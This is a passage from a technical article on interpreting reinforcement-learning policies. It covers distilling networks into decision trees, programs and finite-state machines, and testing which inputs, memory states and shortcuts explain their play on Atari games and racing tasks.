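Blüml and colleagues conclude that networks consistently learn shortcuts, but a drop in score can have other causes. In one altered version of Kangaroo, the monkeys and falling coconuts are gone, so the player can walk safely to the top. The PPO networks in *HackAtari* scored 0 on this version, but so did networks trained on it from the start. Without monkeys to punch, an untrained network rarely earns points, so it gets too little reward to learn from. The original networks probably failed because they had never learned to climb, not because they had learned a shortcut. In Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, networks trained on the altered version did well, so the original networks' failures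 there reflect what they had learned.

### When only the network fails

The 2018 racing programs read only two of the 29 sensors, and they lasted longer on new tracks than the networks they were extracted from. This suggests that the other 27 were unnecessary and that using them may have made the networks drive worse on new tracks.

The suggestion is weak because NDPS chose its programs partly for their reward, so a program could leave out a sensor that was useful to the network. Because the program drives more slowly, it may also be able to do without an input that the network needs. The cautious networks in the later retest also transferred with all 29 sensors.

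The inputs that a student ignores are better evidence about the network when researchers selected the student only for fidelity and its fidelity is high. If such a student ignores an input, that input isn't needed to reproduce the network's behaviour in training. The network may still react to it outside training, so it is a plausible cause of differences in how the two generalize.

A researcher could test a suspected sensor by running the network on the new track with that sensor's readings replaced by ones recorded at similar moments on the training track. If the network then stays on the road, the sensor probably contributed to the crash. Setting the sensor to zero would be a poorer test, because zero might also be a reading the network had never received in that situation.

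A student can also rely on different inputs than its teacher does, as the power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds did. Anyone who read that tree as a description of the network would have been wrong about which inputs the network relied on most.

### When only the student fails

If the network succeeds where its student fails, the network may be using memory, a feature that the student can't compute, or a distinction too fine for a small tree. The student's data may also have contained too few similar states. The following tests help distinguish these explanations.

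| Test | Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Let the network take over just before the student fails | The network recovers | It knows something useful that the student did not learn |
| | The network fails too | It normally succeeds by staying out of such states |
| Add similar states to the student's data, with the network's actions | The student improves | It had too little data |
| Allow the student more leaves | The student improves | It was too small |
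| Give the student more features or recent observations | The student improves | It lacked information |
| Change one input to the network and keep the rest fixed | The network's action changes | The network uses that input |

The toy Pong tree has passed only the first test. It can miss a ball near the edge of the screen, while the network succeeds from the same starting position. Nobody has reported whether more data or more leaves would fix the tree.

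On Atari games, trees often seem to fall short of their teachers because they lack the right features. In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies*, trees that tested one reading at a time could not come close to their teachers' performance, even with many nodes. Trees with 64 nodes that could also test the difference between two readings, such as the height of the paddle minus the height of the ball, matched or beat their teachers on six of eight games.

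Delfosse and colleagues found something similar when they removed distances, speeds and other relations from the inputs. The trees got worse on six of nine games, while the networks that read object positions got clearly worse on only one. This suggests that the networks can work out the relations they need from the positions, which a small tree can't easily do.

If a larger tree performs better, that doesn't always show what was wrong with the smaller one. A large tree can approximate a slanted boundary with many small steps, so extra leaves can make up for a missing feature on states like those seen in training, but not on states far outside that range.

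A poorly grown tree is also easy to mistake for one that is too small. In Tennis, a harder relative of Pong, a 64-node program could not match its teacher. The researchers then extracted two 32-node programs, one for when the player is above the opponent on the screen and one for when the player is below, and added a test to switch between them. The pair did better than the 64-node program with almost the same number of nodes, so the tree-growing algorithm, which picks one split at a time, had probably missed a useful first split.

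### Turning recurrent networks into finite-state machines

Memory is harder to examine because a recurrent network stores it as a long list of numbers with no obvious meaning. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) addresses this by turning such networks into finite-state machines. Each machine has a limited number of memory states, each with one action, and the next state depends on the current state and the observation.

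1. Run the trained network and record its memory and its processed observations at every step.
2. Train two autoencoders on these recordings, one for memory and one for observations. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs it. Here each number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1.
3. Insert the autoencoders into the network, so that everything it remembers or observes passes through these codes. If performance drops, train the new network to match the original's action probabilities.
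4. Run it again, list every code and every transition that occurs, and merge states and observations that are equivalent.

Koul and colleagues first tried this on artificial tasks where they knew how a policy should use memory. One task needed no memory, one could be solved only by counting steps because the observations were useless, and one needed both memory and observations. The method recovered the correct kind of memory use.

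They then applied it to six Atari games. A perfect Pong policy needed only three memory states and ten distinct observations. The networks didn't meaningfully use memory in some games, and in others they didn't meaningfully use their observations and in effect played a fixed sequence of actions.

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020) extended this work in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*. They found that merging equivalent states often combined moments that look different to a person, so they kept the unmerged machines. They then studied each machine's decision points, the states where the next state depends on the observation. At each decision point, they deleted every branch except one and checked whether the score dropped. The table shows one machine for each of seven tasks.

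| Task | Decision points before | Decision points after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Breakout | 5 | 0 | 404 | 404 |
| Seaquest | 18 | 0 | 2,580 | 2,580 |
| Space Invaders | 35 | 0 | 1,820 | 1,820 |
| Cart-pole | 7 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | 79 | 2 | −77.1 | −79.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 249 | 230 | 204.9 | 197.3 |

Removing every decision point from the machine did not lower its score on any of the seven Atari games studied. The machine then followed a fixed sequence of actions, regardless of what was on the screen. In all three control tasks, the machine kept some decision points.

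A fixed list of actions can work because these versions of the games were deterministic: the same actions always lead to the same game. The result shows that the policies did not need their observations to earn their scores, but the original networks may still have used them. The Space Invaders machine had 35 places where an observation made a difference before Danesh and colleagues removed them.

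Randomness would help show whether a network responds to the screen or has only learned a sequence of actions. If the game sometimes repeated an action by chance, the fixed list would soon be out of step and fail, as would a network that had only learned a sequence. A network that still responded to the screen might recover. The networks that Blüml and colleagues tested had trained with such random repeats, so they could not have relied on a fixed sequence and had to respond to something on the screen.

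### A readable student is a hypothesis

One Pong network in the study by Danesh and colleagues had two very different descriptions. The full state machine had 383 states and no decision points, like a policy that plays from memory. After merging, it had three states and 12 distinct observations, like a policy that reacts to the screen. Both scored a perfect 21. They produce the same actions in a deterministic game, so ordinary play can't show which is closer to how the network works.

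Trees have the same problem when two features are nearly identical in training. The Pong tree from Delfosse and colleagues largely ignored the ball, while the printed Pong program used the ball in most of its tests and the opponent in only one. The two had different teachers, so each could accurately reflect its own teacher. But a tree-growing algorithm picks whichever feature fits the data slightly better, and when two features have a correlation of 0.996, that choice may depend on a few unusual frames. A tree could therefore use the opponent's paddle even if its teacher used the ball.

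Many rules fit the same training behaviour, so an extracted tree or program is best treated as a hypothesis about the network. It becomes useful when it predicts what the network will do in states where other plausible rules would act differently.

For example, a researcher could extract two trees from the same Pong network, one without access to the opponent's position and one without access to the ball's. Suppose each tree picks the network's action in 97% of ordinary frames. The researcher would then freeze the opponent, collect frames in which the two trees pick different actions, and run the network on each. If the network picks the same action as the tree that uses the opponent's position in 90% of these frames, that tree describes the network better, even though it will lose the game. If the network agrees with each tree about half the time, neither describes it well, and the network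 may be combining the two signals or using something else.
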